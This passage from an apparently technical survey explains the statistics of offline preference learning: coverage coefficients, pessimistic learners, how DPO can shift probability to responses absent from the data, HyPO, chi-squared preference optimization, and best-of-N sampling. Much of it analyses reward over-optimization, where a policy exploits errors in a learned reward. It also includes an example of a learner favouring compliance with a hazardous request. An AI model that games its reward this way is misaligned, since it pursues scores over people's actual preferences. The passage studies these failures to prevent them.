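The pessimistic policy does better because one comparison is not enough to rule out a first weight of −1. As long as the confidence set contains the true weights, the pessimistic value of response 2 is at most −1 and that of response 1 is at most −0.9. With v = 0, response 3 has a value of 0 and no penalty, so it beats both. Response 4's penalty shrinks like 1/√n, and the learner switches to response 4 once this penalty is small enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's regret is at most a constant times log(1/δ)/√n.

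No annotator saw response 4. The data still cover it, with Λ close to 1, because its only non-zero feature is the one on which responses 1 and 2 differ. This relies completely on the assumption that the reward is linear in the features.

Zhu and colleagues then prove a lower bound of the same form as their upper bound. Among problems where Λ for the optimal policy is at most Λ₀, every learner has a worst-case regret of at least a constant times Λ₀√(d/n), given enough comparisons, more than six features and Λ₀ of at least 2. Their construction has d/3 prompts with three possible responses each. At each prompt, two responses are candidates for the best. One of them has two possible rewards, and only a fraction 2/Λ₀² of the comparisons provide information about which reward is correct. If the two rewards are close enough together, these few comparisons cannot reliably distinguish them, and any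 learner will choose wrongly at some prompts.

The upper and lower bounds agree on how regret depends on coverage, the number of features and the number of comparisons. They do not settle how regret depends on the range of rewards, because the lower-bound problems use small weights. The factor of 1/γ could therefore be partly an artifact of the proof.

The results for neural networks are weaker. Zhu and colleagues give an error bound for non-linear rewards, but it contains a term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and does not shrink with more data. They also note that their algorithm may not be directly implementable for a neural network, and they suggest approximations, including penalties that keep the trained policy near the original one. Chi-squared regularization is a penalty of this type with its own pessimistic guarantee.

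A KL penalty can make a separate lower confidence bound unnecessary. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with learners that maximize estimated reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. It proves that acting directly on the estimates reaches an error of ε with a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε, the same rate that earlier work obtained with pessimism.

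The reason is that the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r̂/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If estimated rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than exp(1/β) times as probable as under the reference policy, so every policy the learner might output has a coverage coefficient of at most exp(1/β). With β = 0.1 this limit is about 22,000, so the coverage exists but may be thin. The result also applies to an objective that includes the KL penalty, whereas the four-response problem is scored on reward alone.

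### What the guarantee is relative to

With enough data, any single-policy guarantee keeps the learner from doing much worse than the reference policy. The method of Zhu and colleagues gives a sharper result. Their theorem allows any fixed v, so v can be the average feature vector of the reference policy's own responses, which can be estimated from samples without annotators. The reference policy then has Λ = 0, so the bound on the learner's regret relative to it is zero. If the linear model is correct and the confidence set contains the true weights, the learned policy's average reward is at least as high as the reference policy's.

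Under single-policy coverage, the learned policy can be much better than the policy that generated the data if the data contain a mixture of good and bad behaviour. Che describes the goal as matching the data-generating policy, which understates what is possible in this case. If the reference policy gives a good answer to every prompt one time in ten, the policy that always gives the good answer has a coverage coefficient of only 10. Jin and colleagues make the same point about demonstrations, where frequent bad actions do not weaken their bound as long as the good actions also appear often enough.

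But suppose a prompt asks for something hazardous, and the reference policy nearly always complies. Annotators have scored compliance 20,000 times, with an average of 0.4, and refusal twice, with an average of 0.9. The formula from the start of this section gives a penalty of 0.01 for compliance and 1.05 for refusal. The lower confidence bounds are therefore 0.39 and −0.15, so the pessimistic learner complies.

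The greedy learner would have refused. Pessimism here means caution about uncertain estimates, and it favours whatever is most common in the data, harmful or not. If the true average for refusal is 0.9, the pessimistic learner loses 0.5. This is consistent with the theorem, which bounds the loss by twice the penalty on refusal, or 2.1, more than the entire range of rewards.

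## A response missing from the data: direct preference optimization

The methods described so far estimate rewards first and then look for a policy that scores well. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method, DPO, that trains the policy directly on the comparisons. This takes less compute, because developers need no separate reward model and don't have to generate new responses during training. But the DPO loss does little to control how probable responses become if they appear in no comparison.

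### How DPO skips the reward model

Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for the policy that maximizes

E_π[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the responses that π produces, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy can take any form, the best one for a reward function r is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

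where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z(x) for free text, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing it by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Putting the remaining terms into the Bradley-Terry formula gives the DPO loss:

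L(π) = −average of log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x)] )

Here y_w is the response the annotator chose, y_l is the one the annotator rejected, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The quantity β log(π/π₀) acts as an implicit reward. If β = 0.1 and the policy doubles the probability of the chosen response relative to π₀ and halves that of the rejected one, the implicit rewards are about 0.07 and −0.07. These rewards imply that annotators prefer the chosen response 53% of the time. Raising that to 73% requires a reward difference of 1, so the policy must increase the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, relative to π₀.

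Rafailov and colleagues describe DPO as optimizing the same objective as reinforcement learning. DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning in their experiments on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters.

### A policy that fits the data and gives an unseen response

Song and colleagues prove that the two methods can differ sharply when a response is missing from the data. Their counterexample has one prompt and three responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives A and B half the time each and never gives C. If β is 0.1 and the true rewards are 0.1 for A and 0 for B, the best policy under the KL penalty gives A 73% of the time, B 27% and C never.

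Now suppose the implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both A and B, so its mean squared error on the data is 0.01. An error of −0.1 multiplies a response's probability by exp(−0.1/0.1) = e⁻¹, or about 0.37. A's probability falls to 27% and B's to 10%. The probabilities must add up to 1, so C has the remaining 63%.

| Response | Reference policy | Best policy under the KL penalty | A policy that DPO allows |
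|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 73% | 27% |
| B | 50% | 27% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 63% |

C can be as bad as the reward range permits. If its reward is 1 lower than the average for the best policy, the new policy loses 0.63 on average. The KL divergence is infinite because the new policy assigns C a positive probability and the reference policy assigns it zero, so the penalized objective is minus infinity.

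Greater accuracy helps with the reward but not with the KL divergence. If the mean squared error falls to 0.0001, C can receive at most about 10% of the probability, but the KL divergence is still infinite.

The example favours DPO because it assumes that the implicit reward is nearly right in absolute terms. Comparisons determine only differences in reward, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. Lowering the implicit rewards of A and B by the same amount leaves their difference unchanged, so the policy in the last column has exactly the same DPO loss as the best policy. The loss would also stay the same if C received 99% and A and B shared the rest in the same proportion. Song and colleagues prove that identity preference optimization, a related method that replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, has the same problem.

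The problem also occurs when C's reference probability is tiny but not zero. If the reference policy gives C once in a billion tries, the policy in the last column has an implicit reward for C of about 2. Even if C's true reward is −1, this error adds only about 0.00000001 to the mean squared error on the data. The KL penalty is now finite, at about 1.25, but still large compared with the reward difference between A and B.

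DPO has a guarantee under global coverage, the worst-case form of all-policy concentrability, which limits every probability ratio to at most some number C_glo. Song and colleagues prove that DPO's regret on the penalized objective is then at most a constant times C_glo · √ε, where ε is the mean squared error of the implicit reward. The bound is proportional to C_glo rather than √C_glo because the proof compares a response from the best policy with one from the learned policy, so the probability ratio enters twice. C_glo is 3 when there are three equally likely responses, but for free text it is far too large for the guarantee to be useful in practice.

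### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can start from the same fixed comparisons, but it estimates the KL divergence using responses that the current policy generates. If the policy starts to produce C, the KL penalty applies immediately. DPO evaluates the policy only on the recorded responses, which don't include C.

This protection also requires a bounded reward model. Song and colleagues point out that a reward model with an unlimited score for C would make reinforcement learning fail in the same way. In practice, developers often clip or normalize rewards, while DPO's implicit reward has no natural limit. If learned rewards lie between −R′ and R′, the policy that maximizes the penalized objective satisfies

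KL(π ‖ π₀) ≤ 2R′/β

The bound follows from writing the KL divergence as the policy's average of r̂/β minus log Z. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at least the reference policy's average of r̂/β, so the divergence is at most the difference between the two averages. Since r̂/β lies between −R′/β and R′/β, that difference is at most 2R′/β, which is 20 when R′ = 1 and β = 0.1.

It is therefore enough for the data to cover policies within that KL divergence of the reference policy. Song and colleagues call this condition local KL-ball coverage. Let C_loc be the largest probability ratio that any such policy reaches. The regret of reinforcement learning is then at most a constant times C_loc · √ε, where ε is now the reward model's mean squared error. In the three-response example, every policy with a finite KL divergence from the reference policy gives C zero probability, so C_loc is 2 while C_glo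 is infinite.

The two coefficients are nearly equal if the reference policy gives C once in a billion tries. A policy that gives C 97% of the time then has a KL divergence just under 20, so C_loc is about 970 million and C_glo is a billion. Both bounds are useless at an error of 0.01. Song and colleagues note more generally that a policy with KL divergence K can have a probability ratio as large as exp(K/π(y | x)). For K = 20 and a response that the policy gives half the time, this is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷.

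Reinforcement learning may still do much better than its bound. Suppose the reward model correctly scores A at 0.1 and B at 0 but mistakenly gives C the maximum score of 1. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective produces C only about 0.001% of the time. DPO could produce C 63% of the time because its implicit reward for C was not capped at 1. But if the reward model also gives A and B the minimum score of −1, the reinforcement learning policy produces C about a third of the time.

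Song and colleagues conjecture that covering only the best policy is not enough for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, because the penalty is too weak to produce pessimism. The chi-squared penalty is meant to address this weakness, since it penalizes large ratios much more heavily.

### Adding a sampled penalty to DPO

Song and colleagues propose hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which keeps the DPO loss on the recorded comparisons and adds a KL penalty on responses that the current policy generates. These responses need no labels, since the penalty depends only on their probabilities under the current and reference policies.

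Song and colleagues compared the methods on TL;DR, a summarization data set, using Pythia language models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The win rates come from GPT-4's judgments of 600 summaries, and each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
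| 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

The reductions in KL divergence are large compared with the variation between runs. The win-rate gain for the smaller model is less certain because it is about 4 points and each method's standard deviation is about 2.5. HyPO also kept the policy closer to the reference policy when training continued for five passes through the data.

Even so, HyPO's policies are far outside the range where the coverage bounds are informative. The average coverage coefficient is always at least e raised to the KL divergence, and for the smaller HyPO model this lower bound is more than 500 billion. The summaries don't have to be bizarre to produce a number that large, because they can have up to 53 tokens (words or pieces of words), and at that length a typical probability ratio of 1.7 per token is enough.

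HyPO's win rates are still below those of full reinforcement learning, and Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalize better than DPO's implicit one. If so, coverage explains only part of the difference between the methods. HyPO also took longer to train than DPO, at four to five hours compared with one to two.

Penalizing low probability on recorded responses can help without any sampling. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, note that several methods add a cross-entropy term, the average of −log π(y | x) over responses from some reasonably good policy. In the three-response example, moving 63% of the probability to C multiplies the probabilities of A and B by e⁻¹, which raises this term by 1 but leaves the ordinary DPO loss unchanged.

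### Whether training reaches such a policy

As Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, the counterexample proves that a bad policy can fit the data, but not that training will find it. The loss is the same for the good and bad policies, so which one training finds depends on the starting point, the optimizer and the structure of the network.

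A step of gradient descent on the DPO loss can change the probability of a response that is missing from the comparisons. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the probability stays the same, but this cannot be true in general for a softmax policy, which makes each response's probability proportional to the exponential of its score. Suppose A, B and C start at 9%, 90% and 1%, and annotators prefer A to B. If training raises A's score by 1 and lowers B's by 1, C's score stays the same, but its probability rises to 1.7% because its exponential is divided by a smaller total. If A had started at 90% and B at 9%, the same score changes would have lowered C's probability to 0.4%. In a neural network, the responses also share weights, so C's own score can change too.

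Song and colleagues observed such a rise in a simulation with 500 unrelated responses. They trained a policy with DPO on 10,000 comparisons among half of the responses, and the average probability of the other half increased. Agarwal and colleagues list a shift of probability away from the recorded responses as a known problem of offline methods. The shift can be useful if the missing response is better than the recorded ones and shares features with them, but if the responses are unrelated, the data don't show whether the missing one is good or bad.

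Pan and colleagues have better evidence when they argue that DPO has no direct signal to promote a good response that is missing from the comparisons. In their experiments, raising the quality of the chosen responses consistently improved the trained model, while changing the quality of the rejected responses had little effect. Collecting more comparisons between mediocre responses is therefore a poor substitute for including a good one.

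### When coverage is not enough

Global coverage guarantees good performance only if DPO can also fit the rewards accurately. Gopalan and colleagues construct a problem where it cannot, even though the reference policy gives each of the three possible responses a third of the time. The best response has a reward of 3, the middle one 2 and the worst 1. The policy being trained has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^(−θ) for the best response, e^θ for the middle one and 1 for the worst.

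Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. Annotators usually prefer the middle one, so DPO raises θ, which also makes the best response less likely. With β = 10, θ is about 0.1. The probability of the best response falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, that of the middle one rises to 36.7%, and the average reward drops from 2 to about 1.97. Reinforcement learning with the correct rewards would set θ to about −0.05 and raise the average reward to about 2.02.

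The failure in this example also depends on the unusual mix of comparisons. If annotators compared all three pairs equally often, as they would if both responses came from the reference policy, DPO would choose a negative θ and improve the average reward. The example is consistent with the bound Song and colleagues prove, because the bound includes the error of the implicit reward, and no value of θ makes that error small here.

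Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO, which adds extra variables to the loss to represent rewards that the policy cannot represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

### When the two methods agree

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares DPO and reinforcement learning when data are unlimited and both methods find the exact optimum. Performance is measured as true reward minus the KL penalty. The result depends on which class of functions is too limited.

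| | Reward class contains the true reward | Reward class does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy class contains the best policy** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy class does not contain it** | Reinforcement learning is at least as good | Either method can be better |

DPO has an advantage when the reward model is the weaker component, which is plausible in practice. Shi and colleagues cite a well-known case where a reward model with 6 billion parameters was used to train a policy with 175 billion. They also prove that when the policy class is too limited, collecting new comparisons during training does not always close the gap, even with a sampling scheme designed to do so.

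The agreement in the top left cell holds only if the comparisons determine the policy. In the three-response example they don't, because many policies minimize the DPO loss and only one of them is optimal, even when both classes contain the right answer.

With limited data, reinforcement learning can outperform DPO even when both classes are adequate. Shi and colleagues construct a task where the reward depends on only k of d features. DPO's error is at least of order d/n for n comparisons, while a reward model restricted to k features has an error of order k · log(d)/n. With 10,000 features, of which 10 matter, the second figure is about 100 times smaller, ignoring constants. The advantage comes from the reward's simplicity, which DPO's implicit reward does not preserve.

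Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the methods agree only if the reference policy is not too strongly opposed to the annotators. For every comparison, they require

log[π₀(y_w | x)/π₀(y_l | x)] > −[r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)]/β

Suppose the reference policy gives a good response 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, the good response's reward is 1 higher, and β = 1. This violates the condition, and the best policy under the KL penalty gives the good response only 23% of the time. DPO with unlimited comparisons and an unrestricted policy also reaches 23%, so the two methods still agree. The condition is better understood as a test of whether the best policy under their shared objective gives the response people prefer more often than the other one.

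That is a limitation for rare responses, whichever method one uses. With β = 0.1, a reward lead of 1 multiplies a response's odds by about 22,000. If the reference policy gives the right answer once in a million tries and otherwise gives an answer whose reward is 1 lower, the best policy under the penalty gives the right answer only about 2% of the time.

### The prompts are still familiar

The separation that Song and colleagues prove concerns missing responses to familiar prompts. Both coverage conditions apply only to prompts that the training distribution can produce, and both regret bounds are averages over that distribution. Reinforcement learning and HyPO generate new responses only for training prompts, so the sampled penalty does not directly constrain the policy on prompts that never appear in training. A prompt that appears once in a million draws contributes only a millionth of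 its KL divergence to the average, so the policy can change drastically on that prompt with almost no increase in the average penalty.

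## Optimizing against an imperfect reward model: how strong the penalty must be

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty scores the responses that the policy produces, but the reward model it uses is accurate only where annotators compared responses. If training keeps raising the learned reward, the true reward can start to fall, which is called over-optimization.

Nobody can measure over-optimization without knowing the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the annotators with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's preferences and optimized policies against the proxy. The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the curve

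R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d = √KL

The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and its training data. The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at d = exp(a/b). If the curve still holds at that distance, a policy with e² ≈ 7.4 times the KL divergence of the policy at the peak has lost everything it gained, whatever the values of a and b.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it over-optimizes too. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that the same curve fits the win rates of DPO and similar methods, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests that offline methods are more susceptible to over-optimization because they regularize the policy using recorded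 responses, which constrains it in the wrong places.

These curves describe the decline after it has happened. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find an explicit law for its effect. A developer therefore cannot use the curves to work out how far a given data set allows a policy to move.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a KL penalty limited how far the policy moved from the initial policy. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score.

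### Missing information or a faulty algorithm

In their work on chi-squared preference optimization, Huang and colleagues give two possible explanations for over-optimization. The comparisons may contain too little information for any algorithm to avoid it, or they may contain enough, but current algorithms use that information badly.

The guarantees for pessimistic learners suggest that the algorithm causes at least part of the problem. But the confidence sets these learners use are hard to compute for a language model. A KL penalty would be a convenient substitute if it had the same effect, since it is easy to compute.

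### Why a KL penalty is too weak

With w again as the probability ratio π(y | x)/π₀(y | x), the KL divergence is the new policy's average of log w. The chi-squared divergence, with the factor of ½ that Huang and colleagues use, is

D_χ²(π ‖ π₀) = ½ E₀[(w − 1)²] = ½ (Cavg(π) − 1)

A chi-squared penalty therefore penalizes the average coverage coefficient. To see the difference, suppose a new policy gives some rare response 10% of the time and reduces the probabilities of all other responses in proportion.

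| Reference probability of the response | Probability ratio | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10 | 0.14 | 0.41 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.60 | 50 |
| 1 in a million | 100,000 | 1.06 | 5,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 100 million | 1.75 | 5 million |

A response that comes up once in a billion tries is a thousand times rarer in the data than one that comes up once in a million. The chi-squared divergence is a thousand times larger for the rarer response, while the KL divergence is only 0.69 higher.

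The faster growth is what pessimism requires. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on the data. The error bound from the first section is √(Cavg · ε²), and for any β > 0,

√(Cavg · ε²) ≤ (β/2) · Cavg + ε²/(2β)

because the geometric mean of two numbers is at most their average. Subtracting the right-hand side from a policy's learned reward gives a value that does not exceed its true reward. The term ε²/(2β) is the same for every policy, so the learner can ignore it and maximize Ĵ(π) − β · D_χ²(π ‖ π₀). The general argument for pessimism then gives, for a comparator π′ with coverage coefficient C′,

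regret ≤ √(C′ε²) + (β/2)C′ + ε²/(2β)

Setting β = ε/√C′ reduces the bound to 2√(C′ε²), which does not depend on the learned policy's own coverage. If ε² = 0.0001 and C′ = 10, the regret is at most about 0.06.

The corresponding inequality for the KL divergence is

E_π[|e|] ≤ β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + β log E₀[exp(|e|/β)]

where e is the reward model's error. Suppose the error is 1 on a response with a reference probability of one in a million. This adds only 0.000001 to the mean squared error, but with β = 0.05 it adds about 485 to the average of exp(|e|/β). A KL penalty therefore works if large errors are exponentially rare, which a low mean squared error doesn't establish.

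If learned rewards run from 0 to R, a KL penalty with coefficient β lets the trained policy make a response up to exp(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy, while a chi-squared penalty limits the ratio to 1 + R/β. With R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limits are about 485 million and 21. Suppose the reference policy produces a response with probability one in a million, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 1 and everything else 0. The best policy then produces that response 99.8% of the time under the KL penalty and 0.002% of the time under the chi-squared penalty.

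Raising β to about 0.33 for the KL penalty would limit the ratio to 21, but it would also restrict the policy where data are plentiful. If the reference policy gives each of two responses half the time and one has a reward 0.5 higher, the KL-penalized policy gives the better response only 82% of the time. The chi-squared penalty with β = 0.05 allows the policy to give it every time.

### Changing one line of DPO

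Huang and colleagues build the chi-squared penalty into a method that, like DPO, trains directly on comparisons. They call it chi-squared preference optimization, or χPO.

For a penalty of the form E₀[f(w)] with a smooth convex f, the best policy satisfies

r(x, y) = β f′(w) + a constant for each prompt

as long as it gives every response some probability. The KL divergence has f(z) = z log z, whose derivative is log z plus a constant, and this leads to DPO. The chi-squared divergence has f(z) = ½(z − 1)², whose derivative is z − 1. But a chi-squared penalty can drive the probability of a poor response to exactly zero, and then the equation no longer holds. Adding a KL penalty keeps all probabilities positive. The two penalties together give the link function

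φ(z) = z + log z

which replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss:

L(π) = −average of log σ( clip[ βφ(π(y_w | x)/π₀(y_w | x)) − βφ(π(y_l | x)/π₀(y_l | x)) ] )

The clip function keeps its argument between −2R and 2R, where R is now the range of true rewards. Training minimizes this loss over the recorded comparisons, so it needs no reward model and no new responses.

The extra z makes large ratios unnecessary. With β = 0.1, a χPO policy can represent a reward difference of 1 by making the chosen response six times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable. This changes the odds by a factor of 60, compared with about 22,000 for DPO. The logarithm is needed only for the derivation, and any positive weight on it gives the same guarantee.

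### The guarantee and its constants

The main theorem of Huang and colleagues states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds for every comparator π′ at once:

J(π′) − J(π̂) ≤ c · [ V e^(2R) · √(C′L/n) + βC′ + V² e^(4R) · L/(βn) ]

Here n is the number of comparisons, C′ is the comparator's average coverage coefficient, and c is an unspecified constant. L is log(N/δ), where N is the number of policies in the class, so a much larger class needs only moderately more data. V is the largest difference between the implicit rewards βφ(w) that any policy in the class assigns to two responses to the same prompt.

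The first term is the error in estimating the comparator's reward. The second is the loss from caution, which grows with β, and the third is the remaining over-optimization, which shrinks as β grows. The best β for a given comparator balances the last two terms and gives a regret of order V e^(2R) · √(C′L/n).

The factor e^(2R) comes from the flat ends of the Bradley-Terry curve. The number of comparisons needed for a given regret grows with the square of this factor, so increasing the reward range R from 1 to 5 multiplies that number by e¹⁶, or about 9 million, even before accounting for V. According to Huang and colleagues, all earlier guarantees of this kind have the same exponential dependence.

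The theorem also assumes that the class contains the best policy under the combined penalty and that V is finite. A finite V limits every policy in the class to a probability ratio of about V/β, which seems to amount to all-policy coverage. Huang and colleagues argue that this restriction is mild with a chi-squared penalty, because the policy they want to find satisfies it anyway. With a KL penalty, however, the best policy can have a ratio of exp(R/β), and a class that contains such a policy cannot have a small limit on ratios.

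Choosing β is hard because the best value depends on an unknown coverage coefficient. Setting β proportional to 1/√n avoids this dependence, but the regret then grows with C′ instead of √C′, which is ten times worse for a comparator with C′ = 100. Huang and colleagues prove that a single β achieves the √C′ rate for all comparators when the policy class comes from a class of bounded reward models, but they do not know how to find that β from data.

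They also analyse a version that trains a reward model and then uses reinforcement learning with a smoothed chi-squared penalty. Its bound does not involve V, and its policy-training step can use extra unlabelled prompts, which are much cheaper to collect than comparisons.

### Where no KL penalty works

To show that the difference is not an artefact of the proofs, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one prompt and four responses. The reference policy gives response 0 half the time, responses 1 and 2 with probability 1/(2n) each, and response 3 the rest of the time. Response 0 has a reward of ½. One of responses 1 and 2 has a reward of 1, while the other has a reward of 0, as does response 3. The learner knows everything except which of responses 1 and 2 has the reward of 1.

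For large n, the chance that neither rare response appears in the n comparisons is about 13.5%. The learner then cannot tell which of the two is better, so no algorithm can reliably compete with the best response. But response 0 is well covered, with a coefficient of 2, so a sensible learner should at least match its reward of ½.

Suppose n = 1,000 and the learner wrongly guesses that response 2 is the good one. With β = 0.05, DPO gives response 2 about 96% of the time and loses 0.48 compared with always giving response 0. With the same β and the same wrong guess, χPO gives response 2 about 0.5% of the time and loses 0.003. The information is equally poor in both cases, so most of DPO's loss comes from the algorithm.

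Raising β to about 0.15 reduces DPO's loss here to 0.03. This fix fails when a second prompt is added whose best response is only slightly better than the others, because DPO needs a small β to exploit the difference. In the combined problem, DPO can lose at least 1/16 with any β up to 1/(2 log n), and at least log 2/(16 log n) with any larger β. The bound for larger β is about 0.006 for a thousand comparisons and about 0.003 for a million. The same increase in data reduces the χPO bound, which is proportional to 1/√n, by a factor of about 32.

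A popular fix, which Liu, Cen, Fisch and their colleagues proposed in 2024, is to add a supervised loss to DPO, like the cross-entropy term that helped in the three-response example. It also fails in this example, because the policies for the two guesses are mirror images and therefore have the same supervised loss as well as the same DPO loss. The method may return either one.

Existing guarantees for this combined loss require a convex class of reward functions, one that contains every average of its members. If the class in the example also contained the average of the two candidate rewards, both rare responses would score ½ under it, and the method would select this more cautious reward. Neural networks do not generally form convex classes. But the counterexample relies on a class with exactly two members and on the learner breaking a tie the wrong way, so it proves that the general guarantee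 fails but doesn't show how often the method fails in practice.

The case against the KL penalty also assumes that plain reward is the goal. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) reports that single-policy concentrability is necessary and sufficient when the objective includes the KL penalty. In the four-response problem with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, however, the best policy under that objective gives the good rare response 96% of the time and has a coverage coefficient of about 1,800, so a guarantee relative to that policy is weak.

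### Results on summarization

Huang and colleagues tested χPO on the TL;DR summarization data, starting from a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The win rates below are averages over three training runs, with standard errors.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
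| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

At the standard setting for DPO, one pass with β = 0.05, the methods are indistinguishable. χPO is better at tolerating bad settings. With β = 0.005, DPO's win rate collapses while χPO's stays above 50%. This is partly because χPO adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty, which regularizes it more heavily at the same β. χPO still over-optimizes, and its win rate at β = 0.05 falls by 8 points between the second and fourth passes. The experiment covers one small model and one task, and it doesn't measure rare failures.

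### Preferences that no reward function can represent

All these guarantees depend on the Bradley-Terry model. If preferences can be cyclic, there may be no best response, and the usual goal is a minimax winner, a policy whose win rate against its toughest opponent is as high as possible. Because every policy ties with itself, this worst-case win rate can't exceed one half, and a minimax winner over all policies achieves it.

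A learner can fail to find a minimax winner even when the data covers one. Huang and colleagues prove this with two problems that differ only in the annotators' preferences. In each, some minimax winner has a worst-case coverage coefficient of at most 2, and the learner knows that one of the two sets of preferences is correct. Yet every algorithm, however many comparisons it gets from the same source, has an expected duality gap of at least 1/8 on at least one of the problems. This means that some opponent beats the learned policy at least 53% of the time on average.

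A policy's quality now depends on its opponents, so to establish that a policy is unbeaten, the learner must know how it fares against responses that may be missing from the data. Huang and colleagues study an iterated form of χPO, in which the policy repeatedly trains against its current version. They prove that it works if, for each policy, the data cover some opponent that does nearly as well against it as the best one. *Beyond Pessimism* (2026) instead adds a KL penalty to the game itself. The game then has a single equilibrium, and the analysis uses the stability of that equilibrium in place of lower confidence bounds.

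### Best-of-N sampling

Over-optimization can occur without any training. In best-of-N sampling, the reference policy generates N responses to a prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. This widely used method often improves results, but a larger N gives the reward model more chances to pick a response it overrates.

Suppose the reference policy gives a certain bad response once in 1,000 tries and the reward model scores it above everything else. Best-of-N returns that response whenever it is among the N samples, which happens 1% of the time with N = 10, 63% with N = 1,000, and 99.97% with N = 8,192.

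Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this using coverage. Best-of-N can return a response only if it is among the N draws, which has a probability of at most N times its reference probability. The coverage coefficient is therefore at most N, and the expected error in the returned response's score is at most √(N · ε²(x)), where ε²(x) is the reward model's mean squared error on the prompt x under the reference policy. Up to constants and logarithms, the regret for rewards between 0 and 1 is at most

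C′/N + √(N · ε²(x))

The first term reflects the chance that no good response comes up, and it falls with N. The second reflects over-optimization and rises with N. If C′ = 10 and ε²(x) = 0.0001, both terms are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 10,000 the second term is 1, which is the entire range of rewards.

With a well-chosen N, best-of-N has regret of order (C′ε²(x))^(1/3), which is about 0.1 in this example, whereas √(C′ε²(x)) is about 0.03. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot improve on this dependence on ε(x) in general, because N has to control both the search for good responses and the protection against wrong scores. Best-of-N can reach the square-root rate if the comparator's average and worst-case coverage coefficients are both small.

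Their remedy, inference-time pessimism, applies the chi-squared penalty as it selects a response, and leaves the model unchanged. The policy it aims for is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · max{ (r̂(x, y) − λ)/β, 0 }

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm draws N responses and finds the λ for which the factors on the right average 1. It then goes through a set of draws and accepts each with a probability proportional to its factor, scaled so that the highest possible score is always accepted. It returns the first response it accepts, or one more random draw if it accepts none.

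In the example above, suppose the overrated response scores 1, all the others score 0.5, and β = 0.1. The factor for the overrated response is then about 6, so the algorithm returns it about 0.6% of the time, however large N is. It needs about six draws on average to accept a response. In general, the number of draws needed grows roughly as R/β, whereas a KL penalty could require exp(R/β) draws.

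Huang, Block and colleagues prove that, with enough draws and the right β, the regret is at most a constant times √(C′ε²(x)). More draws do not weaken this guarantee, but actual performance can still fall as N grows if it starts out better than the bound. The right β again depends on quantities that are usually unknown.

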